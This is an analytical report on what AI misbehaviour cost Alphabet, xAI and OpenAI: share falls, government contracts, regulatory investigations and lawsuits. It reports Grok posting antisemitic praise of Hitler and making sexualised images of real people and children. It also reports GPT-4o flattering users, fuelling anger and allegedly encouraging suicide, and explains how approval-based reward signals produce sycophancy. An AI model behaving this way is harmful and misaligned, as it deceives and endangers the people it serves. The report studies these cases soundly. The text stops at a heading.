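A loss of $73 billion is hard to explain by the image feature alone. Alphabet's shares were trading at about 19 times expected annual profits, according to a Bloomberg analysis that TechCentral reprinted. At that ratio, $73 billion equals about $3.8 billion of profit a year, and the image tool, which was less than a month old, can't have been earning close to that.

Fear for Google's search business could explain the fall. Investors worried that people would take their questions to another company's chatbot. Tom Graff, chief investment officer at the financial adviser Facet, called Alphabet's falling behind in AI "a clear and present danger". Forecasts put Google's search revenue for that year at nearly $200 billion, and the business produced most of Alphabet's profits. If investors valued search at $1.2 trillion, about two thirds of the company, and Monday's news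 made them think Google was six percentage points more likely to lose it, that would account for the whole fall.

Investors had worried about this for some time. In June 2023 the Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik downgraded Alphabet because he thought its push to put AI answers into search could depress advertising prices (Fortune, 2023). He said the company had gone "from too slow to too fast in AI". In December 2023 the shares rallied when reviewers liked the first Gemini models. By February the shares were moving on any sign of how Google stood in AI, including the images.

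How much of the fall was a penalty for the images themselves depends on how investors connected them to search. Investors may have feared that users who disliked the images would take their searches elsewhere, in which case the loss was a reputational penalty for misalignment. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research warned on the day of the fall that Google might come to seem "an unreliable source for AI", and that competitors would gain more if many users grew concerned about its "hallucinations and bias". Alternatively, investors may have had no view on the images but concluded that a company which launched such a product was behind its rivals, in which case an ordinary technical failure would have done as much harm.

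Reitzes mentioned both bias and hallucinations, and neither his note nor the share price can be used to separate their effects. Opinion also varied more than the fall suggests. Shmulik, who still did not recommend buying Alphabet, said he felt compelled to defend it. He thought Google would be in the best position to combine AI answers with ordinary search results once the public trusted such answers. In his apology on the Friday, Raghavan had stressed that Gemini was separate from search and advised readers to rely on search for news, but the shares fell on the next trading day.

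### The Bard advertisement

A year earlier, Alphabet had lost even more after an ordinary factual error. Google announced Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. In fact, the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken it. Reuters pointed out the mistake, and on 8 February Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value. Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, was one of many journalists who linked the mistake to the loss.

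Reuters reporters Coulter and Bensinger (2023) attributed the fall to both the error and a Google event that "failed to dazzle". Microsoft had launched the new Bing the day before, and its shares rose while Alphabet's fell (Reuters, 2023). Alphabet's shares had also climbed 15% since the start of the year, so investors had recent gains to protect if the event disappointed them. Investors traded nearly three times as many shares as usual, and the price was down 9% at one point. We can't tell from the daily price change how much of the $100 billion loss came from the telescope error, the event or Microsoft. The figure also isn't adjusted for the movement of the wider market.

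The telescope mistake offended nobody and was easy to correct, yet a fall of this size followed it. This suggests that investors were reacting mainly to Google's position in AI, which makes the competence explanation of the Gemini fall more plausible. Microsoft's experience that month supports this reading, because neither the errors in its Bing demonstration nor Bing Chat's threats moved its shares much relative to the market. The Bloomberg analysis suggests this was because Google had about 91% of searches worldwide and Bing about 3.4%, so AI in search threatened Google but gave Microsoft a chance to grow.

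The comparison has weaknesses. Journalists found the errors in Bing's demonstration a week after the launch, when the excitement had faded, and Microsoft earns most of its money from products other than search. Three episodes at two companies are also too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that how far a company's shares fall depends more on how much business it could lose to AI than on how badly its chatbot behaved.

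## What did Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images cost xAI?

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused two international scandals within six months. In July 2025 it praised Hitler on X, the social network that xAI owned. Around the turn of 2026 it made sexualised pictures of real people, including children, at users' request. xAI had no listed shares at either time, so the damage can't be measured by a fall in its share price. The July posts probably delayed a deal with the American government by about seven weeks, but the deal brought in almost no money. The images hurt xAI more. Several countries blocked Grok for a few weeks, X had to restrict it, and complaints over the images account for an unknown part of a $530 million legal reserve. Investigations in Britain and the European Union were still open in late 2026 and had not led to a fine.

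### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic claims and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a robot Hitler in a 1992 video game. The posts followed an update meant to make Grok less "woke" than its competitors, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract*. xAI said the same day that it was removing the posts and had acted to keep Grok from posting hate speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

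A chatbot's system prompt contains instructions that the developer places before every conversation. xAI had apparently added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims, and later removed it, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to a "code path", software that feeds instructions to Grok's account. For 16 hours, the update had restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault.

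That explanation is plausible. Grok replies in public threads, and if a thread is full of extremist remarks, a model told to match the tone will probably write more of them. Microsoft had blamed a similar tendency to copy the user for some of Bing Chat's hostility. xAI wanted Grok to be blunt but presumably did not want it to praise Hitler, so this was an alignment failure that resulted from deliberate instructions. xAI could also fix it quickly, because deleting instructions takes far less time than retraining a model.

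The posts don't seem to have delayed xAI's next model, Grok 4, which the company launched on 9 July. Linda Yaccarino resigned as X's chief executive the same day but did not give Grok as a reason.

Poland's government asked the European Commission to investigate, according to heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract*. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's replies for insulting President Erdoğan, not for antisemitism. Several Democratic members of Congress objected to the US government's plans to use Grok. More than 30 advocacy groups later argued that using it went against the Trump administration's own efforts to keep ideological bias out of AI.

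### The civilian deal that xAI lost and regained

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other US government agencies. Its managers met xAI's staff in early June 2025 and came away keen to use Grok. One employee told WIRED that when colleagues asked the managers if they were sure, they replied, "No, we gotta have Grok". The paperwork was well advanced by the end of June. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes an xAI service agreement that a government reseller posted, with a file marked as approved by the GSA on 26 June.

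In early August the GSA announced partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not xAI. WIRED then reported that the agency had dropped xAI from the planned offering, and two people involved said they believed Grok's antisemitic posts were the reason. The GSA did not confirm this. It told FedScoop that it was treating all companies equally and that a missing model "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

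Another possible reason is Musk's public quarrel with President Trump in early June, when Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. But the GSA kept preparing the deal for weeks afterwards. In the week after the posts, its managers were still asking what had happened to Grok, and staff had to tell them about the news. The agency was also still testing Grok in August, which might have delayed the deal even without a scandal, although the posts gave the testers an obvious reason to take longer. The posts are therefore the most likely cause, but the direct evidence is the belief of two unnamed people.

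The loss did not last. On 25 September the GSA announced an agreement that let federal agencies buy Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027. An official told FedScoop that the agency's safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July failures and looked for their cause. The GSA then approved Grok 4 for use within the team's guidelines. The agency may not have been entirely free to refuse. In late August the White House had told it to make Grok available "ASAP", according to a WIRED report that Landymore cites in *White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk’s “MechaHitler” AI*.

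The delay cost xAI a trivial amount of revenue, because AI companies were charging agencies so little. OpenAI and Anthropic charged each agency $1 a year. xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months, or 28 cents a year, so even with 500 agencies it would have earned only $360 a year less than at $1. The lower price is weak evidence that xAI was penalised, because Google, Microsoft and Meta had also agreed to charge less than a dollar, and Musk may have chosen the number 42 as a joke.

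Companies accept such prices because they hope agencies will get used to their product and later pay for more. The September deal included what the GSA called an "upgrade path" to fuller subscriptions, and xAI promised dedicated engineers to help agencies use Grok. The seven-week delay may have given competitors a head start with those customers. USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try different models, also opened in August without xAI, which was still missing on the day of the September deal. Nobody has reliably estimated what the delay and the absence from USAi cost xAI.

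### The Pentagon's $200 million ceiling

On 14 July, six days after the posts, xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received awards with the same ceiling under the same programme. The department said it was "excited to work" with all of them.

The award doesn't show that the Pentagon examined the posts and judged them harmless. Procurement takes months, so officials may have settled the award before 8 July and seen no reason to reopen it. But a September press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said xAI's inclusion "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months. Warren asked whether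 Musk had gained an unfair advantage from his months as a government adviser. The department had six days to postpone the announcement but did not do so.

The $200 million is the most the department may spend, and how much it has spent on Grok is unknown. The award shows that one large customer was still willing to deal with xAI, and set the same spending limit for it as for its competitors, but it can't be used to calculate how much money the company kept.

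### The images, and who was responsible for them

In late December 2025, users of X found that they could reply to a photograph and have Grok edit it to undress the person shown. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of them appeared to be women, and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. The last figure is rough because the ages were estimated using Google's Gemini. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok had made at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

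X blamed users. In early January, its safety team warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Users were certainly responsible for what they asked for, but X could have prevented much of the harm by making Grok refuse, as it showed by adding restrictions within about three weeks. Under the test for mixed cases, the episode therefore counts at least partly as an alignment failure.

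Safeguards were thin before the scandal. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report on internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item".

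xAI had also sold permissiveness as a feature. Its image tool had a "Spicy" mode and its voice chat an "Unhinged" one. The company that later owned Grok told investors that such modes were "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. xAI presumably did not want sexual pictures of children, but it did want a tool that refused less. Part of what the images cost was therefore the price of a business decision, and that decision may also have brought in users. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March 2026 report in Le Monde that Vergnolle links to. If they are right, he expected the scandal to pay.

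### Blocks, restrictions and investigations

X first limited image-making with Grok on its platform to paying users, which Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called "totally unacceptable" in a statement reproduced in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. In mid-January X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). X gave up much less than Google did with its six-month pause, because Grok went on making pictures of people and lost only a use that many countries forbid.

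Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January, and all three had restored access by early February. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI that month and later told investors that regulatory action could include "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", as quoted in The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026). The blocks were a commercial cost, but a few weeks without Grok in three countries can't have lost xAI much revenue.

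The investigations could become far more expensive, but they have moved slowly.

| Proceeding | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Ofcom, on X's duties under the Online Safety Act | Open in October 2026, with a narrower scope and no provisional finding |
| British Information Commissioner | Opened a separate investigation in early 2026 |
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Undecided in early December 2026 |
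| French prosecutors | Investigation under way in March 2026 |
| Lawsuits over the images and the training of Grok | Allegations before the courts in September 2026 |

Ofcom opened its case on 12 January. Later that month it welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). By October it had set aside its questions about children's access to pornography on X, after the company closed a gap in its age checks. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), that gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom is now focusing on illegal content, for which it can still fine X up to 10% of its revenue. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images because the Act does not cover that. A developer could therefore cause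 the same harm through a private chatbot and face a smaller penalty.

"This is not spicy. This is illegal," a European Commission spokesman said of Grok's sexualised images on 5 January, as quoted in UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. The Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Eleven months later it still had not reached a decision. The €120 million it fined X in December 2025 was for misleading verification badges and poor transparency, not for Grok's images.

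Plaintiffs in the lawsuits claim that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails" and trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Neither claim has been proved. The European Union has also banned AI tools that digitally undress people, starting in December 2026. Every developer has to comply, so xAI's competitors also bear some of the cost of Grok's behaviour.

### What SpaceX told its investors

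After buying xAI, SpaceX had to disclose xAI's legal troubles when it prepared to sell shares to the public. As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

That is the largest published figure connected with the images, but the reserve also covers other disputes, and in December the images had only begun to spread. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, still attributes the whole reserve to the explicit images. No published breakdown shows what share is for the images; if it were a fifth, for example, the expected cost would be about $106 million. The reserve is also only management's estimate of what the company will probably have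 to pay, so the final bill could be higher or lower.

In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX warned more generally that harmful output from Grok could lead to further claims, investigations and damage to its brand, and said that third parties had already used its AI for improper purposes. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents because investors can sue over an omission, so the warnings show that SpaceX's lawyers took the problem seriously, but not how likely the company thought each loss was.

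In the same document, SpaceX acknowledged "periods of decreased Grok app downloads and user activity" but attributed them to competitors' new models, its own product cycles and changing habits. It did not mention either scandal in that passage. Vergnolle cites an outside estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, after the July posts and mostly before the images. That rules out a collapse in usage after the posts, but not a smaller loss.

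It is also hard to tell whether the images led staff to leave. An investor group complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out Musk's remark in March, after a series of departures, that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group also asked why SpaceX had not discussed testing whether xAI's assets had lost value. Some people may have left because of the images, but people also commonly leave AI companies because of mergers, reorganisations and attractive offers elsewhere.

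### Did Musk's money and connections cushion the penalty?

Damage to a company's reputation hurts it less if its owner can fund it from his other businesses, or if a government keeps buying from it for political reasons. Musk had both advantages, and the order of events gives some idea of how much each mattered.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | Musk and Trump fall out in public |
| 8 July 2025 | Grok's antisemitic posts |
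| 14 July 2025 | Pentagon award |
| Early August 2025 | GSA announces partnerships without xAI |
| Late August 2025 | White House tells the GSA to restore Grok |
| 25 September 2025 | GSA agreement with xAI |
| 6 January 2026 | xAI announces $20 billion of new funding |
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom opens its case; the defence secretary says Grok will join the Pentagon's networks |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX's purchase of xAI takes effect |

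If Trump's favour protected xAI, that protection should have been weakest in summer 2025, when he and Musk were estranged. The GSA's behaviour fits this fairly well, since it left xAI out during the estrangement and brought it back after the White House stepped in. In *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, Roytburg (2025) took the agreement as a sign that relations were improving. But GSA managers had wanted Grok all along, and their testers eventually approved it, so the White House may only have made the deal happen sooner.

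Political favour explains the Pentagon's award less well, because the award came during Musk's quarrel with Trump. Musk still had allies in the administration. Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff, worked for xAI and was promoting its government plans on the day of the award. But three competitors without Musk's connections received awards with the same ceiling, and the simplest explanation is that the department wanted every leading American model. Its decision to put Grok on its networks in January 2026, at the height of the image scandal, is better evidence that the scandal did not matter much to the department. But relations between Musk and Trump had recovered by then, so the decision could also reflect political favour.

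Investors did not abandon xAI over the antisemitic posts of July 2025. Four days after the posts, SpaceX was reported to have agreed to invest $2 billion in the company. This doesn't show that Musk had to rescue xAI, because the investment was part of a share sale that xAI had arranged before the posts. In January 2026 xAI raised $20 billion, mainly from outside investors, at a reported value of about $230 billion. That was roughly double the $113 billion at which Musk had valued xAI and X together in March 2025. The January round is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the sexualised images, because its reported terms dated from November.

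The merger is a worse guide to xAI's value. It priced xAI at $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had to decide how much Grok's reputation was worth. The merger did make a penalty easier to survive, because a much larger company now bears xAI's legal costs. That company also rents out its spare computing power to customers who have little reason to care how Grok behaves. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for some of that computing power until May 2029, according to a passage of the filing quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*. At that rate, 13 days of payments would cover the $530 million reserve.

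Outside shareholders can't do much about Grok either. SpaceX launched an offer to British retail investors on 4 June 2026 as part of its wider share sale, according to its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026). Musk's special shares carry ten votes each and let him choose most of the board, so investors who dislike Grok can't replace him. They can sell their shares or offer less for them, but a lower price would be hard to link to Grok because SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellite internet.

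The costs remain, and SpaceX's other shareholders now bear part of them. SpaceX says it buys less insurance than many other companies do. Political support is also less useful abroad, where most of the action over the images took place. American officials have pressed Europe to enforce its online rules less strictly, but it will be hard to judge whether that has helped X until the European Commission decides.

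The connections can also become a liability. About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 came from federal agencies, and the company warned investors that its government business could depend on which party holds power. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, over alleged offences by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. SpaceX now owns X and Grok, so a government that wants to punish either one can pursue a much richer company.

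## Do users punish a chatbot that flatters or harms them?

People often prefer a chatbot that flatters them, so a developer can make a model's flattery worse and see its ratings rise. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. When it removed GPT-4o altogether that August, users protested until OpenAI restored it. There is little sign that flattery has driven customers away from OpenAI. The larger threat is from at least 50 lawsuits that blame ChatGPT or OpenAI for deaths, injuries or delusions. In late 2026 it was still unsettled whether OpenAI was legally responsible for any of these harms.

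### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy can come from the same training that makes a chatbot helpful. In reinforcement learning, a developer can score the model's answers on several "reward signals" at once. If one signal is users' approval, training tends to reward agreeing with users, because people usually like being agreed with. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" instead of giving better answers.

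Whether a chatbot flatters users depends largely on how much weight its developer gives to their approval. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if approval makes up a fifth of the total score, but the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5 if approval makes up half. The flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than a third, so a developer can end up with a chatbot that flatters users without intending to.

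### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This is roughly what OpenAI believes happened. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

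Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour found nothing alarming. In an A/B test, which compared a small share of users given the update with everyone else, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone, and none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and a week after the launch it wrote that this "was the wrong call".

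By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so most users had the flattering model for less than a week.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and probably did so accurately. A fault in the chatbot's arithmetic would have lowered its ratings, but this fault seems to have raised them, so the usual commercial check on quality favored the faulty model.

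OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to consider blocking a launch over a model's personality or other behaviour, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. If OpenAI keeps the promise about blocking launches, it will sometimes hold back a model that users would have rated highly. That continuing setback is probably larger than the withdrawal, which embarrassed the company for a few days and lost it the update's other improvements.

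The episode had no visible effect on ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, mentions 500 million weekly users. By February 2026 there were 900 million. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the episode, but with weekly users up 80%, any loss can't have worried the company much.

### The protest when GPT-4o disappeared

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, and users protested again.

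The protesters were a committed minority. OpenAI said before the second removal that only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the group's size, because free users could not choose the model. Still, 0.1% of 900 million users is 900,000 people, most of them paying customers. A company that removes a flattering model therefore risks losing some of its most loyal subscribers, while few people are likely to cancel because a model agrees with them too much.

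The protest doesn't prove that people wanted flattery, because subscribers had also built working habits around GPT-4o and OpenAI gave them no time to adjust. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people used either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2 without being told which, and users of the newer model were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again. But they wanted help with short economic decisions, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may judge a replacement very differently.

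### Experiments on what people prefer

The best-known evidence that people prefer flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

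Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned either a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't. Those with the flattering chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher and trusted it more. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. But they became surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise.

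These results probably overstate the appeal of flattery. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have just disliked being condemned. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval anyway. A smaller experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), suggests that the choice of comparison matters a lot. Participants rated their trust in a chatbot that opposed them at 4.56, one that agreed with them at 5.17, and a balanced one at 5.49. The gap between the last two could be chance, but the agreeing chatbot was not rated as more trustworthy than the balanced one.

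In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked one to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

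The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it as time went on, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Because the researchers set the schedule of conversations, the results don't show whether people would have come back more often on their own.

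Conlon and Schwardmann reach a less worrying conclusion. Their 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give away, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported what the user was inclined to do. A second version, told to flatter more, had a gap of 59 points. People found the second version slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The 95% confidence interval for that change is about −3.1 to +0.1 points, which rules out any sizeable gain from extra flattery.

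| Study | Chatbots compared | Participants | Effect on preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Approving or disapproving | 800 | Approval made people 13% more likely to say they would return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, free choice | Flattering, neutral or challenging | 500 | 54.6% chose the flattering one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or extra flattering | 1,500 | Extra flattery made people 1.5 points less likely to want it again |

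The three results can all be true. People seem to like agreement up to a point, especially when they talk about their own lives, and today's chatbots may already be near the level most people like best. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies and found that every one favoured the user's side, with no clear trend since 2024. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to make their models more or less sycophantic.

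### What flattery does to revenue

If flattery makes people more willing to return, it may bring in money for as long as nobody objects. But none of these experiments measured spending, and people who like a chatbot may not pay for it. A subscriber on a fixed monthly price pays nothing extra for talking twice as long, while the developer pays for the computing power behind every reply. Flattery raises profit mainly if it persuades people to subscribe or keeps them from cancelling, or if the company earns money from their attention in other ways.

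Users rarely report a chatbot's flattery as a problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a much less sycophantic one, and rated the two similarly on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery and found reports of damaged trust in only about 1.29% of them. Some users defended the flattery as good for their mental health.

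Cheng and colleagues suggested in their preprint that people might change their minds once they recognized the flattery, as they would with a friend whose praise turned out to be insincere. This has probably happened with some users. One participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who ask chatbots for personal advice, complained that the chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear". But learning about the flattery did not give every user a reason to leave. Others in that study valued the affirmation because they had nobody else to give it, and the August protest came more than three months after OpenAI had publicly called its model sycophantic.

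Public attention made OpenAI act quickly. But the April update was easy to notice because it changed the behaviour of a familiar product overnight, and people could compare the two versions. If a model has always been somewhat sycophantic, users don't see a sudden change. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues used replies from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, five months before the update, as the flattering answers. That version was already telling people they were right when most human readers thought they were wrong, but it attracted far less attention.

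### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The people a chatbot hurts most badly often can't cancel a subscription, and their families sue instead. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged their son, gave him instructions and discouraged him from telling his family. According to *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, Orlins's openly partisan summary of the complaint, they also claim that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

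OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of the product, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company says that its terms forbid users from asking about self-harm, that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services more than 100 times. Both sides are quoting from the same sealed chat logs, so outsiders can't check either account.

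More cases followed.

| Lawsuits | What the plaintiffs claim | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Raine, August 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide | OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 |
| Seven suits, November 2025 | ChatGPT contributed to four suicides and fed three people's delusions | Claims, unproven |
| Tumbler Ridge, 37 suits, April and September 2026 | OpenAI failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the first seven |
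| A mother's suit, mid-2026 | ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide | Claims, unproven |
| Wan, October 2026 | GPT-4o planned an epilepsy patient's withdrawal from her medication | OpenAI had not yet answered in court |
| Habib, Hill and Works, October 2026 | ChatGPT led a 15-year-old to suicide and two adults into psychosis | Newly filed |

Several of these suits complain of sycophancy without calling it that. In the Wan case, the family claims that GPT-4o praised their daughter for refusing a blood test that could have shown her falling drug levels, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI had barred users from overriding its rule protecting copyrighted text, and could have done the same with a rule on medical advice. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said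 it had since discontinued the model. It withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after the daughter reportedly died.

Some outside evidence supports these plaintiffs' accounts of how chatbots behave. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of the messages it examined. The logs came from conversations that had gone badly, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. It also doesn't show that the flattery caused the delusions, since a person who is becoming ill may steer a chatbot towards such replies.

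The Tumbler Ridge cases are different because most of the blame falls on how OpenAI's staff handled a warning about a user, and only the part about ChatGPT's replies to the shooter concerns alignment. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in British Columbia killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for violent content eight months earlier, and the company had closed it, but she opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim safety staff wanted to alert the police and the public relations department overruled them. OpenAI calls this false and wants a Canadian court to hear the first seven cases.

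Liability was still unsettled in late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, reporting from the San Francisco proceedings, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. A California court is handling many of the claims together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and the lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) expect their three October suits to join that group. Handling the claims together makes each case cheaper to bring, which should encourage more lawsuits.

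It is too early to estimate what these claims will cost. If fifty suits settled for a hypothetical $10 million each, the total would be $500 million, or about 56 cents for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Punitive damages or several hundred more plaintiffs would greatly increase that total, and insurers may not cover it. A court could also order changes to the product. Mathias Habib's parents want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI more than the damages, because it would shut out future customers.

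Governments have also acted. Florida is suing OpenAI and Altman, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Since January 2026 a California law has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue over violations. After the Raine suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though Thubron notes that it relaxed some of its other mental health restrictions a month later.

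### Character.AI gives up its teenagers

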